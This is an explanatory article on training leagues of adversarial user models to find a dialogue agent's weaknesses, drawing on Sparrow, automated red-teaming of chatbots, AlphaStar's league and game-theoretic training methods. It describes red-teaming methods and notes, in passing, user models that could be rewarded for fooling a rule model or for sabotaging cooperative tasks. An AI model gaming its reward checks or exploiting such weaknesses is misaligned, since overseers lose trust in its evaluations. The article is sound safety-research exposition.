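# Leagues of adversarial user models for finding a dialogue agent's weaknesses

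## Dialogue agents, self-play and the proposal for a league of user models

A dialogue agent is an AI system that converses with people, such as a chatbot. Its developers want to find its failures before the public does, and for a long time they mainly paid people to try to make it misbehave. This is slow and expensive, so researchers also have a second language model, called a user model, play the user's side of the conversation. A user model is adversarial if its developers trained or prompted it to make the dialogue agent fail.

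A league is a population of opponents that an agent trains against, made up of current models and frozen copies of earlier ones. The idea comes from games. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, in a league where some opponents existed only to expose its flaws. In 2022 another DeepMind team, which had built the dialogue agent Sparrow, suggested in a single sentence that a league of simulated users could do the same for a dialogue agent.

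### Policies, rewards and the penalty for drifting

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. It assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed. For a language model, the actions are tokens (words and pieces of words, written one after another) and the observation is the conversation so far. A reward is a number that scores the result. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected reward.

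A program can determine who won a StarCraft game but not whether a conversation went well. Developers therefore collect human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would judge a given response. The dialogue agent then trains on these predictions.

A policy trained only to maximize reward tends to repeat one high-scoring output. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained policy π and its starting model π₀, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of π(token) × log[π(token)/π₀(token)]. It is zero when the two agree and grows as π puts more weight on tokens that π₀ made unlikely. Subtracting a multiple of the divergence from the reward discourages the policy from drifting away from π₀.

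Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained an adversarial user model to ask a chatbot opening questions, and rewarded it when a classifier judged the chatbot's reply offensive. Before this training, 3.7% of the model's questions drew an offensive reply. With reinforcement learning and the weakest of three KL penalties, the figure passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. The strongest penalty gave questions about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human adversaries. Strengthening the penalty therefore increases variety but lowers the success rate, and somebody has to decide how strong to make it.

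### Self-play and how it runs in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. In the simplest form, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls vanilla self-play, each new policy trains against the one just before it. This keeps the opponent at roughly the right strength. An agent learns almost nothing from playing an opponent it already beats nearly every time, and self-play avoids that problem without anyone having to supply better opponents. It has worked very well in chess and Go.

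Explaining where it goes wrong requires some terms from game theory. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any other way of choosing.

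An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors by vanilla self-play can beat each previous version of itself without making any progress. If it starts out favouring rock, the next version learns paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the StarCraft results, describes the underlying fault as forgetting, where an agent may keep improving against its current self while losing the ability to beat an earlier one.

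Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed that self-play depends on an assumption that can fail, namely that a policy which beats the latest version also beats all earlier versions. This holds in a transitive game, where each agent v has a rating f(v) and the outcome between agents v and w depends only on f(v) − f(w), but it fails in a cyclic game, where an agent's wins against some opponents are necessarily balanced by losses to others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, and Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game in the broad class they studied is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. An agent can therefore improve in general while some of its changes only trade wins against some opponents for losses to others.

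The same cycle could occur in dialogue. Developers might train an agent to resist users who claim professional authority, and the user model might then switch to emotional appeals. If training against those appeals erodes the earlier resistance, claims of authority will work again. This example is hypothetical, and whether real dialogue agents cycle this way is an empirical question.

### Fictitious play

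The classic remedy is fictitious play, which G. W. Brown published in 1951. Each player keeps a tally of the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to the whole tally instead of to the last move. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the method is called fictitious because each player acts as if the opponent were following a fixed strategy, when in fact the opponent is adapting too.

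Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Suppose both players open with rock and break ties between equally good moves in the order rock, paper, scissors. Their positions are identical, so they always make the same move. After the opening rock, both play paper for three rounds, scissors for five, rock for seven, and so on in longer and longer runs. The table gives the tally at the end of each of the first six runs and the average gain per round that a best response to that tally would earn.

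| After round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain of a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.11 |

The values in the last column would stay at 1.00 forever under vanilla self-play, because the newest version always plays a single move, which another move always beats. They shrink towards zero under fictitious play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the players' average strategies under fictitious play become impossible to exploit in the limit.

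The guarantee covers only the average of all past play. In any given round, a player still makes a single move that a prepared opponent can beat, so a developer who keeps only the latest policy does not get the guarantee. Convergence is also slow. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, showed that in rock-paper-scissors with random tie-breaking, the remaining error shrinks, with high probability, no faster than about one over the square root of the number of rounds. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many rounds, as happens in the table between rounds 9 and 36.

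The average does not always settle on a single point, either. Some zero-sum games have a range of equilibria, and Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some of these games the average approaches the range but keeps moving near or within it, however the players break ties. This is a fairly mild defect, since every point in the range is safe. Fictitious play can fail more seriously in games that are not zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that in the 1960s Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. It does converge in some other kinds of game, including those where all players want the same thing. A conversation between a person and a dialogue agent is only partly cooperative, and no theorem of this sort obviously applies to it.

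For games too large to write out as a table, researchers use fictitious self-play, which uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to opponents drawn at random from all earlier policies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found this too weak for StarCraft and extended it into the league.

### How Sparrow was its own user

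*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) introduced Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answered factual questions and could run a web search and show the user what it had found. Sparrow was a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. It is a historical system by the standards of late 2026, but its training method is still worth describing in detail because the league proposal extends it.

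The team wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not to make threats, offer financial advice or pretend to have a body. They then collected two kinds of human judgement. In one task, people read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several continuations. In the other, called adversarial probing, each participant saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then reported whether it had. The team used the first task to train preference models, which predict how much people would like a response. They used the 14,576 conversations from the second to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule.

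Glaese and colleagues compared asking people to make the agent break a particular rule with asking them to elicit anything harmful, using 1,078 conversations and an earlier, merely prompted version of the agent. People who targeted a particular rule were more likely to get that rule broken. The effect was especially clear for rules that seldom come to mind, such as the one on financial advice, even though the general probers could see the full list. The general probers also found at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered. These results come from people rather than user models, but they are the closest evidence in the Sparrow work that a set of specialised probers finds more than a single general one, and that dropping the general one would be unwise.

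In reinforcement learning each episode consisted of a single statement. Sparrow received a conversation so far, together with a prompt telling it which role to play, and wrote the next turn as User, as Agent or as the author of a search query. The conversations came from four places:

- a dataset of questions that people had asked online;
- conversations between Sparrow and human annotators, some friendly and some adversarial, cut off at a random point;
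- questions from a red-team language model, which was Chinchilla prompted, by the method of Perez and colleagues, to produce questions on risky subjects such as medicine and law;
- dialogues that Sparrow had itself generated earlier in training.

Training began with a buffer of opening questions and partial conversations. At each step the system drew one, had Sparrow add a turn, and scored that turn. If the turn was well formed and its reward was above a minimum, the longer conversation went back into the buffer, where a later step could continue it, up to twelve statements. Sparrow could therefore work through whole conversations with itself while learning from only one turn at a time. Because the threshold kept its worst replies out of the buffer, Sparrow presumably got less practice at recovering from them.

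An Agent turn received its preference score plus the average of its scores on all the rules, minus small deductions for length and a large one for bad formatting. A User turn received only a preference score, which rewarded the sort of question that people like to see. A KL penalty kept the whole policy near its starting point, for the reason Perez and colleagues had given. Although Sparrow played both roles, they were not opponents, because the User earned nothing when the Agent broke a rule. The adversarial pressure came from the human conversations and the red-team model, and neither adapted to Sparrow's replies during a training run.

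### What the training achieved

When paid participants tried to make the finished Sparrow system break a specific rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. For most rules, its rate was well below that of the baseline models. The five rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice showed no such improvement. Glaese and colleagues attributed this partly to collecting less data on these rules, out of concern for the participants, and partly to persuasive search results that misled Sparrow.

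The 8% is best read as a measure of what British crowdworkers could do in 2022, in a single conversation that the attacker also judged. Raters also disagreed about some conversations. When two people independently re-rated conversations for whether any specific harm rule had been broken, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, is more relevant to the league idea. The team trained simplified agents, without search or reranking (generating several answers and keeping the best), and varied the rewards and the training conversations. Rewarding preference alone made people like the agent more but also made it break more rules. Adding either red-teaming conversations or the rule reward reduced violations, and adding both gave the lowest rate, while people still clearly preferred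 the agent to the prompted baseline. Adversarial conversations therefore helped even when the reward already punished rule-breaking. The comparison does not show how much the simulated user contributed, because the added data mixed human probing with the red-team model's questions.

### The proposal

Glaese and colleagues made the suggestion in their description of the training method. They first noted that their sources of conversation were in effect user models with different interests and behaviours. As a possible next step, they suggested a league of such simulated users, each "optimised to probe different aspects of the main agent's behaviour", and cited the AlphaStar paper. "Main agent" is AlphaStar's term for the agent that the league is meant to improve, in this case Sparrow.

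The proposed user models would be "optimised", so they would move on to whatever questions the agent still handled badly. Sparrow's red-team model was a fixed prompt, and would have kept asking the same kinds of question however well Sparrow learned to handle them. The paper gives no further detail on how to build a trained user model. It does not specify the aspects to be probed, the number of user models to train, the reward, or whether old versions should stay in the league to guard against forgetting. Sparrow's User turns earned reward for being likeable, which would be of little use to a prober. The obvious replacement is to reward the user model whenever the rule model reports a violation, but this would also reward it for fooling the rule model or for writing things no real user would write.

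Memory is also a constraint. To train a single policy, the Sparrow team already had to hold five models in memory at once, which they did by freezing four fifths of the network's layers and sharing them among all five.

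## How AlphaStar's league worked

StarCraft II is a real-time war game for two players. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. They can see the enemy only near their own units, so they have to send scouts. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, and AlphaStar had roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. No single strategy is best, because an army that easily beats one opponent can lose badly to another. Self-play can therefore keep cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors but with far more than three options.

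Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning against the opponents in the league.

### Learning to imitate people

In the first stage, the team trained a separate network for each race on 971,000 recordings of games by players in the top 22% of the public rankings. Each network received what a player could see at each moment and learned to predict what that player did next. The team then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players with very high ratings, which raised the Protoss network's win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96%.

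This stage was meant mainly to produce a network that could play in many of the ways people play. The team therefore also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z, from each recording. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and all the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z alongside the state of the game, which let it learn to carry out a given strategy on request. In 10% of cases the team set z to zero so that the network could also play without instructions.

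The resulting human-imitation policy could build every unit in the game and ranked above 84% of human players on the public ladder. Every agent in the league started from this policy, and some were repeatedly reset to it.

### The three roles

Twelve agents trained at the same time in the league, four for each race: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. An agent received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. At intervals, the system added a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a new "player". The copy no longer learned, but agents still in training could face it as an opponent. The three types of agent differed mainly in which opponents they played, when the system copied them and whether it reset them afterwards.

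A main agent had to beat every other player in the league. It played 35% of its games in self-play against the current main agents, which were about as strong as it was. Another 50% were against frozen players from the league's whole history, to guard against forgetting. The last 15% were against earlier main agents that it could no longer beat and against past main exploiters. If it had no trouble with either group, it used these games for more self-play.

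The reinforcement learning library DI-engine includes an open-source version of the league that shows how such a check can work. In *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, the program first looks for a past main exploiter that the main agent beats in fewer than 30% of games. If it finds none, it looks for an earlier main agent that the current one beats in fewer than 70% of games. It uses self-play only if both searches fail.

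A main exploiter plays only against the main agents. It succeeds if it finds one fast attack that a main agent cannot handle, even if most other opponents would stop that attack easily, so it does not need to be good at StarCraft in general. DeepMind compared exploiters to friends who help a player train, and who are most useful when they keep attacking the player's weak points instead of trying to become champions themselves.

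League exploiters train against all the frozen players, including the frozen exploiters, to find strategies that nobody in the league can beat. A main exploiter may find a fault that only the latest main agent has, but a successful league exploiter has found one that the whole population shares, perhaps because every agent began from the same human games. Main exploiters do not target the league exploiters, so a league exploiter's strategy can be fragile too.

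Main agents train against exploiters only as frozen copies, so they do not encounter an exploiter's discovery until the system has frozen a copy of that exploiter. They keep playing each copy for as long as it remains hard to beat.

| Role | Opponents | When the system adds a frozen copy | Chance of a reset at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% forgotten main players and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | 0% |
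| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or earlier versions when the current ones are too strong | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | 100% |
| League exploiter | All frozen players | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% |

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Plain fictitious self-play picks every past player as an opponent equally often. Vinyals and colleagues found that this wasted many games on players that the agent already beat almost every time. They instead used prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which decides how often the agent faces each player based on its record against that player. A central program keeps these records in a payoff matrix, a table of how each agent scores against each opponent. Separate machines play extra games to keep the table up to date.

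Suppose that agent A is training and that B is one of the candidates to play against it. PFSP chooses B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over every candidate C. The function f turns a win rate between 0 and 1 into a weight, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Vinyals and colleagues used two versions of f:

- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that beat A most often;
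- f_var(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents at about A's own level.

The exponent p is a positive number that controls how strongly f_hard concentrates on the hardest opponents. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a reimplementation that follows the published pseudocode and uses p = 2 for the main agents. DI-engine also uses p = 2 for its main agents.

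In this invented example, an agent beats its three possible opponents in 90%, 60% and 20% of games. With p = 2, f_hard gives them weights of 0.1² = 0.01, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.81. Dividing each weight by 0.81 gives the shares in the table. For f_var, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.16, which add up to 0.49.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share under uniform sampling | Share under f_hard, p = 2 | Share under f_var |
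|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 20% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 79% | 33% |

With p = 1, the hardest opponent's share under f_hard would drop from 79% to 62%. An opponent that the agent always beats gets no games, whatever the exponent.

A league needs f_hard because exploits are, in the words of Vinyals and colleagues, "strong but rare". Imagine a league of 200 frozen players in which the main agent wins 90% of its games against 199 of them but only 5% against the last, an exploiter. Under uniform sampling, the agent plays the exploiter in about one game in 200. Learning to beat it 90% of the time would raise the agent's average win rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. If that also lowered its win rate against everyone else by half a point, the average would fall slightly, so training to maximize the average would leave the weakness in place.

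Under f_hard with p = 2, the same exploiter gets about 31% of the games. That share shrinks automatically as the agent learns to cope, to about 11% once the agent wins half the time and 0.5% when the exploiter is no harder than the others. This weighting trains the agent to improve something close to its worst result against any opponent, instead of its average result. Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to this worst-case goal. They considered the goal especially important in a game with many cycles, where an agent with an excellent average can still be easy to exploit.

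The other weighting, f_var, would be useless for this purpose, because in the 200-player example it gives the exploiter less than 0.3% of the games, fewer than uniform sampling does. But f_hard gives the most weight to opponents the agent never beats, and an agent that loses every game learns almost nothing about which of its actions were better than others. f_var instead gives the most weight to opponents against whom the outcome is most uncertain, because x(1 − x) is the variance of a result that is a win with probability x and a loss otherwise. Main exploiters used f_var, and so did struggling main agents.

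Main exploiters start from the human-imitation policy and soon face far stronger main agents. When a main exploiter's chance of winning is below 20%, it can play earlier versions of the main agents, chosen with f_var, and work up to the current ones. Vinyals and colleagues write that this happens "half of the time, and if" the chance is below 20%, which leaves it unclear how the two conditions combine. DI-engine uses only the win rate, as do Liu and colleagues, who set the threshold at 10%.

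### Freezing and resetting

The system froze main agents on a fixed schedule, but it froze an exploiter when the exploiter reached the 70% threshold or ran out of time, since some exploiters might never reach the threshold. The league kept copies of those that ran out of time, but PFSP seldom selected the harmless ones. Vinyals and colleagues report a training speed of about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, so 2 billion steps take roughly 11 hours.

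After saving a copy of a main exploiter, the system always reset the exploiter to the human-imitation policy. It reset league exploiters with a probability of 25% and never reset main agents. The resets were meant to increase diversity. An exploiter that continued from its last success would probably try variations on the same attack, while one that started again could build on the whole range of human strategies. League exploiters may have been reset less often because they had the harder task of beating the whole league, but Vinyals and colleagues do not explain the 25% figure.

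Resets discard training, so they make sense only if an exploiter can recover quickly. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later reimplementation, noted that AlphaStar's exploiters could become competitive with a main agent within one training period after a reset. The *TStarBot-X* team needed more than ten days to train for the same number of steps, so a smaller laboratory could not copy the schedule unchanged.

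### Keeping human strategies in play

Reinforcement learning soon narrows an agent's play, even if the agent starts by learning from human games. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it handles them badly at first and loses more often, so training pushes it back towards ground units. It would have to find a long sequence of correct actions by chance to learn that aircraft can win. DeepMind described this as a vicious circle in which neglected strategies look worse and worse because the agent has stopped practising them.

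The team used human data in two further ways to prevent this. The first was a KL penalty, which was later also used to keep Sparrow close to its starting model. It kept every agent close to the human-imitation policy throughout training. An agent could still change its play, but only if the change won enough games to offset the penalty.

The second was the strategy summary z, which the team used for the main agents. Before a game, the system drew z from a human recording, and the agent could earn extra reward for following it. One type of reward was based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's building order into the human's. Another was based on the number of entries that differed between their lists of units, buildings, effects and upgrades. Each type was active with a probability of 25%, so the agent sometimes chose its own strategy and sometimes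 had to try to win with one that was out of favor. This let a single network keep practicing many strategies. In its public games, AlphaStar played without z and chose its own strategy.

All of this depends on a large supply of human examples. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that the method suits only fields where such examples exist, and that choosing what to record in z required knowledge of StarCraft.

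### Scale and results on the public ladder

The league ran for 44 days. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, 384 in all, and played 16,000 matches at once. By the end, the league had almost 900 players, or about 75 frozen copies for each agent in training. The networks were small, with 139 million weights each. Sparrow has 70 billion, about 500 times as many, so a league of the same size made up of Sparrow-like models would have needed far more computing power.

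Vinyals and colleagues tested the three main agents on Battle.net, the game's official online service, where players face opponents of similar rating. AlphaStar played anonymously, and only against people who had agreed to take part. It had to move a camera around the map as a person does, and could perform at most 22 actions in any five seconds. A professional player who co-wrote the paper approved these conditions as fair.

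The final Protoss agent (rated 6,275) won 25 of its 30 games, and the Terran (6,048) and Zerg (5,835) agents won 18 of 30 each. All three reached Grandmaster, the top division, and together they ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. The human-imitation policy had an average rating of 3,699, which put it in the top 16% of players. Reinforcement learning in the league raised AlphaStar to the top 0.5% after 27 days and eventually to about the top 0.15%.

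### What each part contributed

The ladder results apply to the whole system, so Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller ablations to see what the parts contributed. These used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and no more than 10 billion training steps. Unless the experiment required otherwise, the leagues had only main agents, which divided their games equally between self-play and PFSP.

Most of the results are Elo ratings, a system that chess players also use. Each agent gets a number, and the difference between two agents' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. Vinyals and colleagues used the formula

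P[1 beats 2] = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the ratings. Equal ratings predict even odds. In the ablations, zero was the rating of a program that never acts. The game's "very easy" computer opponent scored 418 and its Elite opponent 603.

AlphaStar depended heavily on human data. An agent that learned without any reached a rating of only 149, well below the very easy opponent. The human-imitation policy scored 936 before any reinforcement learning, which then raised it to just 1,020. Adding the KL penalty brought it to 1,400, presumably because an agent that forgets most human strategies loses to them, and adding z brought it to 1,540. Perez and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stronger KL penalty made an adversarial user model's questions less successful, though more varied.

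The team also compared ways of choosing opponents, by Elo and by how much agents forgot. They measured forgetting as an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Minimum win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

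Self-play alone had nearly as high an Elo as self-play combined with PFSP, so by Elo alone, past players would seem to add almost nothing. But self-play's lowest win rate against its past versions was 46%, so it typically lost to at least one of them more often than not. The two methods that used only past opponents forgot much less but improved much more slowly. Combining PFSP with self-play kept the fast improvement of self-play while limiting forgetting.

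Elo has this limitation because it assumes the game is transitive. Rock, paper and scissors would all receive the same rating, and the formula would predict even odds between any two of them, although one always beats the other. Balduzzi and colleagues argued that in such games it makes more sense to measure a whole population, and introduced relative population performance to do so.

The calculation starts with a table of how often each member of one population beats each member of another. The table defines a game in which each side picks a member, or a random mixture of members, to play for it. If P is the table and p and q are the two sides' mixtures at a Nash equilibrium, the measure is pᵀPq, the first side's expected score. *NeuPL* (2022), a later paper on training populations, explains that some mixture from the first population scores at least this much against every mixture from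 the second.

For example, suppose one population contains rock, paper and scissors, the other contains only rock and paper, and a draw counts as half a win. The first population does best by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. It then scores two thirds against both rock and paper, so its relative population performance is 67%. Adding ten more copies of rock to the second population would not change this score, because a new member matters only if it can do something that no mix of the existing members can.

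The team tested the exploiters with both measures. A league of main agents alone produced a main agent with an Elo of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The league's relative population performance rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

The increase of 284 Elo points is considerable, but the win rate it implies depends on the formula used. By the formula above, the agent from the full league should beat the one from the league without exploiters in 67% of games. Vinyals and colleagues also give a formula based on the normal distribution, which they treat as roughly equivalent, and it predicts 76%. The KL penalty alone had added 380 points, more than both kinds of exploiter together, although the size of each effect may depend on what else is in the system.

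The rise in population performance is more dramatic but harder to interpret. It describes the whole league, including the exploiters, so part of it may come from the exploiters' unusual strategies rather than from any improvement in the main agent. Developers of a dialogue agent usually want to release a single agent, so the main agent's Elo is more relevant to them. Vinyals and colleagues do not say which population each league faced, so the order of the three percentages means more than their exact values.

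There are also two reasons for caution about the Elo result. First, the test opponents were 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, plus the full league's first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters. An agent that had trained with league exploiters may have had an advantage against the last group. Second, a league with exploiters trains more networks, and the ablation does not separate the benefit of the exploiters' roles from that of the extra computation.

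During training, part of the network estimated how likely the agent was to win. This estimate used information about the opponent's units that was hidden from the agent, as well as information about the agent's own units. In another ablation, the team removed the hidden information, and the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82% to 22%. The agent did not need this information after training.

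### Whether the main agents became harder to exploit

The team also checked whether the main agents in the full league were becoming more robust. They trained 17 validation agents, each to follow one hand-picked strategy, such as an early attack with cannons or an early switch to flying units. These agents never joined the league. As training went on, there was a rise in the share of validation agents that the main agents beat in more than 80 of 160 games. (A caption in the paper reverses the winners and losers, but the graph's label and the main text both describe this improvement.) People already used these strategies, and the human recordings may well have included them, so the test gives less reason for confidence about attacks that no human has tried.

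The main exploiters' results got worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as another sign that the main agents were becoming robust. This is reasonable evidence, but each exploiter had at most 4 billion steps to get from the human-imitation policy to a working attack, while the main agents kept improving. The decline shows that weaknesses became harder to find within that limit, though many may have remained.

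Vinyals and colleagues used the payoff matrix to count cycles, which they defined as groups of three players in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first, each in at least 70% of games. Among the Protoss players, about 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat both the older ones and the exploiters. The team also calculated which mixture of players would be hardest to exploit at each point in training. It consisted mostly of recent players, whereas old players would have kept returning to it if the league had been cycling. One main agent entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had overtaken it completely.

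A few months later, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), a group that included two members of the AlphaStar team, published a theory that partly explains this pattern. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, they proposed that games people enjoy share a shape in which height represents skill and width represents the number of different strategies at that level that can beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, very wide in the middle and narrow again at the top. They proved that Go, for example, contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. An agent that trains only against its latest version could therefore keep switching between strategies at one level almost indefinitely.

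They also proved that a population can escape cycles in a simplified game whose strategies form separate layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. At each step, a new strategy replaces a member of the population, but only if it beats all the current members. This procedure converges if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. Roughly, once the population covers a layer, a new strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer. The requirement to beat every member, rather than just do well on average, is close to what f_hard encourages, and Czarnecki and colleagues presented their results as a justification for league training. The proof applies to zero-sum games with this layered structure, and nobody has shown that conversations with a dialogue agent fit that description.

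The ladder could not establish how exploitable AlphaStar was. Vinyals and colleagues chose anonymous games against changing opponents to estimate its strength fairly, and they stated that these conditions did not directly measure how well it would hold up under repeated play. Someone who met AlphaStar once, without knowing it, could not study its habits or refine an attack over repeated games. The team halted the midpoint test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because it was no longer anonymous after 50 games. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version and later beaten a prototype that used the camera, praised the 2019 system but added that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". The ladder is a poor model of how people try to make a dialogue agent fail, because they can retry as often as they like and tell one another what worked.

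## What later work in games found about exploiters

AlphaStar was a single project with an unusually large budget. Later teams built smaller leagues and found that the exploiters were the first part to stop working well. Researchers studying Go trained new exploiters against programs that already beat all the earlier exploiters.

### Policy Space Response Oracles

AlphaStar's league is a loose relative of a more general procedure called Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO treats whole policies as if they were single moves in a much smaller game. It works as follows:

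1. Give each player a starting policy, such as acting at random, and play games to fill in the payoff matrix.
2. From the matrix, calculate a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability of using each policy on that player's list.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy. These opponents are frozen.
4. Add the new policies to the lists, play the games needed to complete the matrix, and return to step 2.

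The calculation in step 2 determines the training method. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives vanilla self-play, and spreading it equally over all past policies gives fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the matrix gives the older double oracle algorithm.

Suppose two players run double oracle on rock-paper-scissors and both start with rock. The best response is paper. In a game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With scissors added, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. No move gains against that mix, so the procedure stops, whereas fictitious play could still be exploited after 36 rounds. But double oracle had to list every move in the game, which Lanctot and colleagues give as an example of its worst case. Listing every strategy would be impossible for StarCraft or for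 conversation, though they also cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium uses only a small part of the available strategies.

AlphaStar's league chooses opponents with PFSP rather than by calculating an equilibrium. PFSP uses only the learner's own row of the payoff matrix, whereas an equilibrium also depends on how the opponents do against one another. PFSP therefore gives ten near-identical exploiters ten times the weight of one, which an equilibrium would not. PSRO trains each policy against a fixed set of opponents and produces a mixture of those policies. PSRO's theory does not cover AlphaStar's approach, which trains all the agents at once and requires the main agent to learn every response in a single network.

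### What the convergence guarantee covers

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game with finitely many strategies, provided that each best response is exact. If neither player's best response gains anything against the current mixtures, those mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. If one does gain, it must be a new strategy, and only finitely many can be added.

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum score against any opponent. It loses that guarantee in other games, where an opponent willing to accept a loss may be able to lower the player's score too. There may also be several equilibria, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that best responses can then overfit to one of them.

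Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, which undermines the stopping rule. When a newly trained exploiter fails, there may be no winning strategy left, or the training may have missed one, and the payoff matrix looks the same in both cases.

A conversation is not zero-sum either, which causes a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested adversaries in games where the players' interests partly or wholly coincide. Ordinary adversaries reduced their partner's score to zero by sabotaging their own side of the task, which revealed nothing about the partner. A user model would do the same in dialogue if it typed nonsense and got credit for the useless reply. Adversaries that had to play rationally still found real weaknesses.

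The number of games required is a further obstacle. With K policies on each side, the matrix has K² entries, and each takes many games to estimate. Researchers were still trying to reduce that number in 2026. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to do without the simulated games, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train on fewer of them. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) covers only games of that kind.

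### A smaller league loses its variety

*TStarBot-X*, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, began with a smaller copy of AlphaStar's league. The copy played only Zerg against Zerg, on one map, and generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. It had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

The main agent kept getting stronger, but in several repeated runs it settled within days on one of two early attacks. The whole league used only a few types of unit. The team lacked the resources for AlphaStar's long training periods. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent and fell further behind as training went on.

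The team responded by starting exploiters from six new policies, each made by training the human-imitation policy further on a subset of human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. They also tried an "evolutionary exploiter", which continues from the most successful past exploiter instead of restarting from an imitation policy. If its training periods were too short, it filled the league with strong exploiters that all played alike, which disrupted the main agent's training.

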